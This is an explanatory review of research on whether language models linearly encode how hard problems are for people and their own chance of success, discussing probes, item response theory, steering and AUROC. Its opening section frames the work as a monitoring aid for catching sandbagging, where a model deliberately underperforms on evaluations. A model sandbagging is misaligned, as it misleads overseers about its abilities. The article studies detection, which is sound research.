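# Whether language models internally represent task difficulty, and whether overseers can use it

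## What difficulty means and how it can be read from a model

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and people use them to solve mathematics problems, write software and answer questions. Their reliability varies widely between problems, and a model may solve a competition problem but fail a question that most adults get right. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have looked for signs of difficulty in the numbers a model computes while it processes a question. A very simple statistical predictor fitted to those numbers can estimate fairly well how hard people find the question, but it predicts less accurately whether the model will solve it. Researchers disagree about what such predictors detect.

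The dispute matters to overseers (the people, teams or systems responsible for checking a model's work) because they can rarely check everything. With a trustworthy estimate of difficulty before the model starts writing, they could decide which cases to send to a stronger model or a human reviewer and which to let through. The estimate might also expose sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability by underperforming on an evaluation. If a model fails a problem that it internally represents as easy, the failure deserves a second look. Outputs alone are a weak guide, especially for detecting sandbagging. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deception.

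### Three kinds of difficulty

"Difficulty" covers three quantities here, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

*Human difficulty* is how hard people find an item, estimated from their success rates, their ratings or the time they take. *Population difficulty* is the share of a reference group of models that fail the item. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) compute it by giving each problem to eight open models from different families and dividing the number of wrong answers by eight. They stress that the result depends on which models are in the group. *Success rate* is the probability that one given model, under given settings, answers the item correctly.

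The three kinds of difficulty can differ for a single question. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle that spread on social media in February 2026, in which someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models and, through a survey platform, to 10,000 people. Of the people, 71.5% chose to drive, so the question is fairly easy for humans. On a single run, 42 of the 53 models chose to walk, which gives a population difficulty of 0.79. Ten further runs per model gave a success rate for each. Claude Opus 4.6 was right all ten times, so the question was easy for that model, while GPT-5 was right seven times and 33 models were never right.

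The phrase "under given settings" matters too. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the car-wash question at 100 metres. When the prompt contained only a template for structured reasoning, the model was right in 20 of 20 trials. When the same template was part of a longer production prompt, it was right in 6 of 20 trials with one such prompt and 0 of 20 with another. A success rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt, sampling settings and reasoning budget (how much reasoning text it may write before it answers).

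A high success rate also doesn't show that a model reached its answers by sound reasoning. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash and measured how strongly seven open-weight models favoured walking. Six failed at 100 metres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, passed, but it had only a weak preference for walking even when the errand was coffee 10 metres away. It favoured driving in general, which happened to be correct for the car wash.

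Nobody can observe a success rate directly. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, so researchers sample several answers to the same question and count:

estimated success rate = correct answers / number of samples

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimated success rates from 50 samples per problem for small models and 5 for a larger, more expensive one. If the true rate is 0.7, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.06 with 50 samples and about 0.2 with 5. Even GPT-5's seven out of ten on the car wash is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. This noise limits how well any predictor can do, because part of the measured rate is luck. A difficulty score calibrated on thousands of students has much less noise, so a predictor may recover human difficulty better than a model's success rate partly for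 that reason.

Researchers sometimes replace the rate with a yes-or-no label. Lugoloobi and colleagues use labels for whether the model's most likely answer is right, whether the most common answer among five samples is right, and whether at least one of the five is right. A problem can be hard by one of these standards and easy by another.

### Item response theory

Raw percentages have a flaw as a measure of difficulty, since they depend on who took the test. If 40% of the entrants solve a problem in an elite contest and 40% solve another in a school quiz, the two problems are not equally hard. Item response theory (IRT) is the standard remedy. It estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, dates from 1960:

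P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. If a test-taker has ability 1 and an item has difficulty 0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a chance of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73. If the item has difficulty 2, the gap is −1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 2.72), or 0.27.

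Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best account for a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. An item that able test-takers miss comes out as hard, even if weak ones never attempted it. The test-takers need not be human. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) fits the same equation to the answers of about 5,000 language models on school mathematics problems. The resulting difficulties are a refined form of population difficulty for language models and contain no information about people.

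Multiple-choice tests need an adjustment because test-takers can guess. If a guess is right with probability c, the chance of a correct answer becomes c plus (1 − c) times the Rasch value. On a five-option item, where c is 0.2, the person with a 0.27 chance of knowing the answer has a 0.42 chance of giving it.

### Easy2Hard-Bench and where its labels come from

Much of the research on difficulty inside models relies on one collection of problems, *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024). It contains six sets and gives every problem a numerical difficulty from 0 to 1. The difficulty labels come from people in half of the sets and from language models in the other half.

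| Set | Problems | Whose answers set the difficulty | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2H-AMC | Competition mathematics | Students in mathematics contests | IRT with guessing |
| E2H-Codeforces | Competitive programming | Contestants on the Codeforces site | Glicko-2 |
| E2H-Lichess | Chess puzzles | Players on the Lichess site | Glicko-2 |
| E2H-GSM8K | School word problems | Thousands of language models | IRT |
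| E2H-ARC | Natural science questions | Thousands of language models | IRT with guessing |
| E2H-Winogrande | Commonsense sentence puzzles | Thousands of language models | IRT with guessing |

Glicko-2 is a rating system from competitive chess. Ding and colleagues treat each attempt as a game between a user and a problem, so a problem's rating goes up when a strong user fails it. The method suits the two websites because it allows for users improving over time, which the Rasch model does not.

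The research repeatedly uses the mathematics set, E2H-AMC. A problem about two people frosting cupcakes at different speeds is at the easy end, with a score of 0.134. A problem near the hard end scores 0.784; solvers have to find how many distinct integers a 16-by-16 table can hold if no row or column contains more than four distinct integers. Each set is scaled separately, so a chess puzzle and a mathematics problem that both score 0.4 are not necessarily equally difficult.

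To test whether difficulty labels from models can stand in for human ones, Ding and colleagues asked volunteers which of two problems was harder and compared the majority vote with their own ranking. On the school word problems in E2H-GSM8K, the two agreed for 94% of pairs. Agreement fell to about 74% on the science set and 73% on the commonsense set, where chance would give 50%, and many participants reported that they could not easily rank those pairs. This is a modest check, with only 50 participants, but it supports treating E2H-GSM8K as a rough proxy for what people find hard. It gives much less support for the other two sets.

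### Activations and linear probes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list at a position using the lists at earlier positions. These numbers are the model's activations, and a single question produces one list for each layer and position.

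A model's activations at each word can reflect only that word and the text before it, so they can reflect the whole question only from its last word onwards. Chat models place a few fixed marker tokens between the user's question and the reply. Researchers like to take activations at these markers because they are identical for every question, so any difference between two questions' activations must come from the earlier text.

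A linear probe is a weighted sum of one such list of activations, with weights chosen so that the sum predicts some property. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, and Lugoloobi and colleagues in later work build their difficulty probes in much the same way. They run the model on a question, stop before it answers, and record the activations at every layer for the last few positions. They label each question with its human difficulty or the model's own success rate. They then fit the weights on some of the questions and measure how well the probe predicts the labels of questions not used for fitting.

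There are three common ways to fit the weights. Ridge regression suits labels on a continuous scale, and minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights. Logistic regression suits yes-or-no labels, and passes the weighted sum through the same S-shaped curve as the Rasch model to give a probability. The difference-of-means method averages the activations for solved and failed problems separately, and uses the difference between the two averages as the weights, so it needs no optimisation.

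The penalty and the held-out questions both guard against overfitting. Lugoloobi and Russell fit each probe on a few hundred questions, typically with thousands of weights to set, and with so many more weights than questions, a weighted sum can reproduce almost any labels, including random ones. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the questions into five parts, fits on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until each part has served as the test. They then reported the best combination of layer and position, which slightly inflates the result because the same folds were used to choose the combination and to score it. Lugoloobi and colleagues were stricter. They chose the layer, position and penalty on one set of problems and evaluated the chosen probe once on another, which for E2H-AMC contained 2,975 problems.

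A probe's high score is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a control in which researchers randomly shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If the probe does nearly as well on the shuffled labels, it is memorising, and its score is little evidence about the model. Linear probes tend to pass this test better than more flexible ones, which is a main reason for using them. For difficulty, the more informative comparison is with question-only baselines, which use features of the problem's text, such as its length or vocabulary, and nothing from the model's attempt at it. If hard problems tend to mention polynomials, for example, counting the word "polynomial" will predict difficulty without any model.

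### Spearman correlation and AUROC

Most of the results are reported with two statistics. One is Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they have no consistent relation and −1 if one reverses the other. For example, if four problems rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by human difficulty and a probe ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. It uses only the order, so a probe can score 1 and still be badly wrong about how much harder one problem is than another. For a sense of scale, Bao and colleagues compared population difficulty with human-derived labels and found correlations of 0.535 on E2H-AMC and 0.354 on HARP, another set of competition mathematics.

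For yes-or-no outcomes, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Suppose a probe gives two successes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two failures scores of 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four success-failure pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC becomes erratic when one outcome is rare. One probe from Lugoloobi and colleagues scored 0.76 on validation problems but 0.29 on a test set of just thirty. The model it was predicting solves about 96% of problems of that kind, which leaves hardly any failures to rank.

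AUROC also depends on which pairs are counted. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem four times and succeeds three times, then attempts a hard problem four times and succeeds once. A predictor gives every attempt at the easy problem 0.8 and every attempt at the hard one 0.3. The eight attempts form sixteen pairs of a success and a failure. Nine are in the right order, one is in the wrong order and six are ties, which makes an AUROC of 0.75. But the predictor's scores don't distinguish successes from failures on the same problem, so if we compare only attempts at the same problem, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

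The first figure is a pooled AUROC and the second a within-problem AUROC. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, treats the gap between them as the part of the pooled score that comes from ranking one problem against another. Like the predictor in the example, a probe on activations from before the answer can estimate the odds of success on a question but can't tell which attempt will succeed, because every attempt starts from the same activations.

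### Decodable and used

If a probe passes every test and accurately predicts difficulty on new problems, then difficulty is decodable, meaning that the information is present in the activations and a weighted sum can extract it. The model may not use that information, however. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe after the model is finished and the probe plays no part in how the model produces its answers. Activations reflect a question's topic, vocabulary and length, which all correlate with difficulty, so a probe could estimate difficulty fairly well by combining these features even if the model never combines them itself.

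There is evidence that this happens with other properties. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined probes for truthful and deceptive answers. It broke a model's activations into many small components and ranked them by how heavily the probe weighted them and, separately, by how much nudging each one shifted the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the components that the probe weighted heavily had little effect on the choice, though a smaller group mattered to both the probe and the choice.

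Steering is the usual way to test whether a model uses the information a probe reads. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Researchers add a multiple of that direction to the model's activations while it writes its answer, then check whether its behaviour changes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that directions found by probes have been used for steering as well as measurement. Lugoloobi and Russell steered a small mathematics model along their difficulty direction, using multiples from −3 to +3, and recorded its accuracy at each setting.

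If altering the direction doesn't change the output, the direction is probably what *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls causally inert. A change in the output shows that the direction has some influence, but a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network. *Pretty Linear Liars* therefore also requires the output to change in the way the altered value would predict. This test works well when the right output is known, as when one shifts a represented number and checks the arithmetic. It is harder to apply to difficulty, because nobody has established what a model should do differently once it represents a problem as easier. The model might write less, check less, or get more answers wrong through haste.

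An overseer who only wants to sort cases by difficulty can use information that the model itself never uses, provided the prediction stays accurate on new cases. Accurate prediction is not enough to explain why a model fails, or to justify relying on the signal in a model that may be hiding its ability.

There are four competing views of the evidence. Lugoloobi and Russell hold that models encode how hard people find a problem, and do so far more clearly than they encode difficulty for other models. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that models also encode their own chance of success separately, and that this signal predicts their failures better than human difficulty does. Bulut argues that probes score well by recognising the problem, and that high pooled scores are not evidence of information about the attempt. The fourth view, for which Bao and colleagues supply much of the evidence, is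 that a model's behaviour, such as whether its answer stays the same when the question is reworded, shows difficulty well enough without examining its internals.

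## The view that models encode how hard people find a problem

Lugoloobi and Russell claim that a model's activations contain a linear signal of how hard people find a problem, that this signal is clearer than the one for how hard other models find it, and that it affects how well the model reasons. The evidence that the signal exists is strong, but the test comparing it with model-derived difficulty is confounded, and the evidence that it affects reasoning comes mostly from one small model.

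### Probes on 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell fitted probes to 60 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from each of three sets in Easy2Hard-Bench and scored each probe by the Spearman correlation between predicted and labelled difficulty, averaged over five-fold cross-validation. The best probes reached 0.88 on the AMC mathematics problems, 0.81 on the Codeforces programming problems and 0.58 on the GSM8K word problems. GSM8K is the only one of the three sets whose difficulty labels come from models.

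The weakest AMC scores are more impressive than the best ones. No model fell below 0.82, including those with half a billion parameters, which can solve few of the harder problems. Base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no training as assistants, did nearly as well as the rest. A few rows from Lugoloobi and Russell's results show the pattern:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AMC | Codeforces | GSM8K |
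|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.5 | 0.839 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 | 0.824 | 0.541 | 0.454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32 | 0.833 | 0.566 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.580 |

Lugoloobi and Russell also report that probes improve with model size. They fit a power law to the gap between each model's best correlation and a perfect one:

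1 − correlation = C × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters, C is a constant, and a larger α means faster improvement. They estimate α at 0.066 for Codeforces, 0.045 for AMC and 0.020 for GSM8K. These exponents are so small that, on AMC, a tenfold increase in parameters closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap, and halving the gap would take a model roughly five million times larger. Size also explains only 40% of the variation in the (logarithmic) gap on AMC, and 12% on GSM8K. Model family can matter more than size. On Codeforces, the 8-billion-parameter Llama in the table beats Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 0.698.

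The weak trend is compatible with the main claim. If anything, it suggests that a model can encode that people find a problem hard without being able to solve it, much as a person can tell that a page of tensor calculus is difficult without understanding it.

### The same signal in 21 languages

Probes fitted only to English problems might be picking up English wording. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* by having GPT-5.1 translate the AMC problems into 20 other languages. They fitted probes on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested them on about 1,000 different problems, either in that language or in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation averaged 0.82 within a language and 0.78 between languages. The drop was similarly small in the other three models.

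Llama-3.1-8B's probes predicted difficulty best around layer 30 of 32 when tested in the language they were trained on, and around layer 16 when tested in other languages. Civelli and colleagues found that the late-layer probe's correlation was 0.18 below the best available when tested in other languages, while the earlier-layer probe's was only 0.01 below in its own language. They infer that models first form a language-independent estimate of difficulty and then refine it into a language-specific one. The best layer was later for same-language tests in all four models, but it was not always near the end of the network. In Qwen3-8B, it averaged 14 of 36.

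Transfer between languages rules out a probe that merely counts English words, but the probe could still rely on topic, length or notation. Translating a modular arithmetic problem into Korean, for example, preserves its formulas and subject matter.

### Whether human labels are better encoded than model labels

The best AMC probe beats the best GSM8K probe by 0.30. From this, Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty well but struggle to represent how hard other models will find a problem. The Codeforces results partly support this, since every model with scores on all three sets did worst on GSM8K. But the sets also contain different questions, so they differ in more than the source of their labels.

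One difference is that GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, while the AMC set pools six contests, from AMC 8 for younger pupils up to the February round of the Harvard-MIT tournament. A probe could do well on the AMC set by recognising the contest, which the wording can reveal. For example, answers in the AIME, one of the six, must be whole numbers from 0 to 999, so its problems often end by asking for m + n, where m/n is the real answer. The labels also partly reflect the contest. To put the six contests on a single scale, Ding and colleagues assumed that entrants at a given level are equally able from year to year, and they used a mathematics community's ratings of whole contests as a reference.

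A probe could achieve a high correlation by recognising only rough tiers of difficulty. A predictor that correctly sorted problems into an easier half and a harder half, without ordering them within each half, would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.87. Recognising the contest alone would give a lower correlation than this perfect split, because real contests overlap in difficulty. Correlations within a single contest would show how well the probes make finer distinctions, but Lugoloobi and Russell report only the pooled correlation.

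Their own results also show how much the question set matters. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AMC score is 0.28 higher than the Codeforces score, although both sets have human labels and differ in subject. The Codeforces score is only 0.09 higher than the GSM8K score, although those sets differ in both subject and label source.

Label noise could account for part of the remaining gap. Ding and colleagues found that people agreed with 94% of their GSM8K rankings, but they tested only pairs of problems whose average accuracy across models differed by more than 0.1. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about the order of problems with similar scores, and if much of that order is noise, no probe can recover it. The GSM8K labels also reflect both human judgements of difficulty and model performance, because Ding and colleagues chose the subset of models whose results best matched those judgements.

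A third mathematics collection gave similar results. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, fitted probes to DeepMath, a large set of problems with difficulty levels from 3 to 9. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.87, about as high as on AMC. GPT-4o produced the difficulty labels, although Lee and colleagues describe them as human annotations. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepMath-103K* that they gave GPT-4o human guidelines for rating competition problems, asked it to rate each problem six times, and averaged the ratings. They acknowledge that this may introduce bias.

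So probes can predict a label that came from a model as accurately as one that came from students. But GSM8K's labels record which problems models got wrong, while DeepMath's are a model's judgments of how hard problems are by human conventions. The results fit a narrower version of Lugoloobi and Russell's claim, in which activations reflect how hard a problem looks by human standards. The comparison between AMC and GSM8K can't establish more than that. The broader claim may still be right, because when Lugoloobi and colleagues later labelled the same questions with both human and model difficulty, human difficulty was still easier to predict.

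Lee and colleagues also checked how much of the DeepMath signal simpler properties could explain. They controlled for the problem's topic, the length of the prompt and the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. The correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 0.82 to 0.29 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 0.87 to 0.43 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. This test is strict, because topic is part of what makes mathematics hard and controlling for it removes some real difficulty, but the correlation left in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is still small.

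The same probes kept some of their accuracy on MATH500, a different set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. Without refitting, they reached correlations of 0.47 for Qwen, 0.41 for Llama and 0.25 for the DeepSeek model. The average predicted difficulty rose with each level in all three models, and the correlations were similar within individual subjects such as algebra. The probes therefore detect something more general than topic, but they rank problems much less accurately than they did on DeepMath.

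### Steering a model towards "easy"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along a direction from a probe fitted to AMC problems. Negative multiples of the direction, down to −3, pushed the model towards "easier", and positive ones, up to +3, towards "harder". They tested the model on MATH500 problems, which they grouped by predicted difficulty to compare accuracy in each group.

Steering towards "easier" raised accuracy in every group, with the largest gains at −3. It also shortened the answers and led the model to write more Python code. Steering towards "harder" generally lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, although steering by +1 improved it on the hard ones.

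Some of the gain came from the model no longer repeating itself, as one of Lugoloobi and Russell's examples shows. The problem is to find how many positive numbers there can be if they sum to 96, their squares sum to 144 and their cubes sum to 216. The model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it ran out of space, both without steering and at +3. At −3 it wrote a short piece of reasoning with some code and gave the correct answer, 64. The researchers call this a reduction in hallucination, though that word usually means inventing facts. They report that the pattern held for most questions.

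The experiment shows that activations along this direction can influence the output, but it is weak evidence that the model uses them *as an estimate of difficulty*. Many kinds of disturbance might free a model that is stuck in a loop, and Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with pushes of the same size in random directions. The result is also slightly odd on their reading, because a model that mistakes a hard problem for an easy one might be expected to work less carefully and make more mistakes, yet this one improved on hard problems. A simpler explanation is that the direction also carries information about style, and that pushing along it moved the model into a concise, code-writing mode that works well for it. Lugoloobi and Russell caution that the effect may be specific to this model.

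Steering looks less helpful in models that already write coherent answers. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes steering reasoning models towards greater confidence after they had proposed an answer. Responses became 8% to 20% shorter, but accuracy fell on harder sets. For example, Olmo 3 32B dropped from 80.8% to 75.8% on AIME problems. The comparison is indirect, because confidence in a proposed answer differs from the difficulty of a question. Still, it suggests that shortening output helps mainly when the extra output was useless.

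In two further studies, steering did not have reliable effects. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, steered models along a difficulty direction and examined the path their activations traced during reasoning. Stronger steering did not produce correspondingly larger changes. Their difficulty labels came from the pooled results of 32 models, so the finding doesn't directly contradict Lugoloobi and Russell's result for human difficulty. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that steering along directions linked to correct reasoning improved some answers and worsened others, and that no steering strength consistently helped.

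The best evidence that models act on an internal signal before they answer comes from *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It identifies directions in a model's activations that are present once the model has read the question and that control how long it reasons. An estimate of difficulty would help a model set that length in advance. But the directions were derived from differences in reasoning length, and nobody has shown that they match the direction that predicts how hard people find a problem.

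### Attention heads linked to difficulty

Lee and colleagues looked for the components that produce the signal. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For each head in the final layer, they silenced all the others and measured how far the remaining head's output pointed along the probe's difficulty direction. They then compared the results for problems at level 9 and level 3.

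In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 responded more to easy problems, and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 responded more to hard ones. But in the DeepSeek model, heads 10 to 13 responded more to hard problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no clear pattern.

Lee and colleagues then doubled the output of one group of heads and cut the other group's output to a tenth. For problems at level 3, the probe's estimate moved from 2.7 to either 1.6 or 3.8, depending on which group they boosted. This test is close to circular, since they had picked these heads for their effect on the same probe. They therefore ran a second test, using one set of problems to choose the heads and another to fit a new probe.

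The second test gave mixed results. When Lee and colleagues tried to make hard problems register as easy, the chosen heads lowered the new probe's estimate by 0.65 in the DeepSeek model and by 0.27 in Llama, far more than randomly chosen heads did. In Qwen, the model in which they had found the clearest pattern, the chosen heads lowered it by only 0.14, while random heads lowered it by 0.37. This contradicts their statement that random heads had weaker or opposite effects. When they tried to make easy problems register as hard, the estimate fell slightly in Qwen instead of rising and barely changed in Llama.

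The effects on behaviour are just as hard to interpret. In one experiment, making easy problems register as harder shortened Qwen's answers by up to 15%, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the model stops early on problems that register as very hard. In a later experiment on the same model, making problems register as easier also shortened answers, by 108 tokens on average. In Llama, making problems register as harder lengthened answers by 267 tokens. The interventions clearly affect how much a model writes, but they don't show a consistent link between registered difficulty and effort.

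### Changes during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also use a training experiment to argue that the signal matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 competition problems of medium difficulty or above. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. They saved the model after every step and fitted new probes to each version.

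The AMC probes stayed stable or improved, especially in the middle layers. The GSM8K probes got worse in the early and middle layers, losing up to half their correlation in places. After removing the linear trend over training steps from both probe quality and accuracy, Lugoloobi and Russell found that versions of the model with better AMC probes tended to be more accurate (p < 0.001), while those with better GSM8K probes tended to be slightly less accurate (p = 0.022). They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies the model's representation of human difficulty and overwrites its representation of model-derived difficulty.

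These results come from a single training run, and successive versions of one model are not independent observations, so the p-values overstate the certainty. Accuracy peaked well before the end of the run, so its trend was not linear. If probe quality followed a similar curve, removing a linear trend would leave the two correlated even if they had no direct connection. The choice of questions is again an issue, because the model trained on competition mathematics, which resembles the AMC set and shares a few problems with it, but on nothing like GSM8K's school arithmetic. Practice on one type of problem could sharpen the model's representation of that type and degrade its representation of another, whatever the source of the labels.

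Gjølbye and colleagues found no sign that reasoning training generally strengthens the difficulty signal when they compared six reasoning-trained models with ordinary models from the same families. On programming problems, probes applied at the end of the prompt predicted difficulty about equally well in both groups. But five of the six had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, and the difficulty labels were again derived from models, so reinforcement learning might still strengthen a signal of human difficulty. A fair test would use repeated runs on several models, with both human and model-derived labels for the same questions.

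### How a model could learn difficulty from human text

None of these studies tests where the signal comes from, but one hypothesis is that models learn it from human-written text, which contains many clues about difficulty. Textbooks usually put easier exercises first, contest archives list problems by contest and number, and forum users say when they can't solve a problem. The text after a problem also varies with its difficulty, since an easy problem may be followed by a one-line answer and a hard one by a page of argument or several failed attempts. Registering difficulty would therefore help a model predict the next word, even if no one ever asked it to estimate difficulty.

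The signal appears in small base models, which fits this account because those models have learned mainly by predicting text. It also appears across languages, which fits if the model connects the same mathematical ideas in different languages.

Models may simply remember particular problems. The AMC set comes from contests whose organizers publish the percentage of entrants who solved each problem, and the problems and solutions have been online for years. Lee and colleagues chose DeepMath partly because it was released after Qwen2.5, which they hoped would limit this risk. But He and colleagues assembled DeepMath mostly from existing material, including questions on the website Math StackExchange, so models could have been trained on many of the problems in some form before its release.

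New contest problems would help to show whether a model estimates difficulty or recalls it from training data. Researchers could fit a probe to old problems, apply it to problems that students first attempted after the model's training ended, and compare its ranking with the students' success rates within each contest. Neither memory of the problems nor recognition of the contest could then explain a high correlation.

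## The view that models encode their own chance of success

A signal of how hard people find a problem is of limited use to an overseer if the model fails on problems that people find easy, such as the car-wash question. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the model's activations also contain a separate, more useful signal of how likely the model is to succeed.

Several groups have predicted a model's success from its activations, and that result is solid. It is less clear how much of the prediction is specific to the model, because models tend to fail on the same questions. The evidence for model-specific information is fairly good for factual recall and weak for mathematics problems.

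### Early work, 2022 to 2024

The idea is several years older than the current dispute. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained models to estimate their own chance of answering a question correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers per question and used the results as labels, so a question with 20 right answers appeared in the training data 20 times as "know" and ten times as "don't know". An extra output added to the model gave the estimate at the last token of the question.

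The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Its estimates transferred unevenly to other tasks, and training on a wider mix of tasks helped:

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on every set except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
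| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Kadavath and colleagues updated the whole model during this training, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the information was there beforehand. A linear probe is better evidence on that point because it leaves the model unchanged.

They also noted that the model might instead be learning how hard questions are in general. To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but trained on different text. They looked only at trivia questions that just one of the models got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions that only A got right and 0.41 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. The estimates therefore depended partly on the particular model, but on average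 they were only about 0.06 higher for the questions that model got right.

P(IK) also changed with the rest of the prompt. It was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question, although no training example had included an article. P(IK) is evidently more than a fixed score for each question, but having the article would make the question easier for anyone, not just this model.

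Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a related signal in models not trained to predict their own success. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, counting an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

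Some components were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented variants "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The components for unknown entities were also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

These components affect what the model does. The chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model sometimes declines to answer questions about entities it doesn't recognise. When Ferrando and colleagues boosted the "unknown" component, refusals rose to almost 100%, and the model declined a question about a famous basketball player. The boost was about twice the size of the activations, and a change that large could disrupt any model. In a more convincing test, they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer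 write to that component's direction, which greatly reduced refusals.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer, so the researchers also looked for components that separated right from wrong answers when the model attempted one. The best component in a small Gemma chat model, measured just before the answer, had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

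### A direction that predicts correct answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked whether a single direction in a model's activations could predict correct answers across different subjects. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and used the difference-of-means method:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

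Here h is the list of activations in one layer at the last token of the question. μ_right is the average of h over questions the model went on to answer correctly, μ_wrong is the average over questions it answered incorrectly, and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (2, 1) for right answers and (0, 1) for wrong ones. The direction w would be (2, 0) and the midpoint (1, 1). A question with activations (1.5, 3) would score 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for both groups.

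They fitted the direction to TriviaQA and applied it without refitting to five other sets. Three tested facts (people's birth years, the countries of cities and the winners of Olympic gold medals), one contained simple sums, and the last was GSM8K. They compared the direction with two alternatives. The first was a predictor fitted to the same trivia questions but using a text embedding, a list of numbers from a separate OpenAI model that summarises the question's meaning. The second was the tested model's stated confidence, given as a percentage when asked. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

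| Test questions | Direction in activations | Text embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
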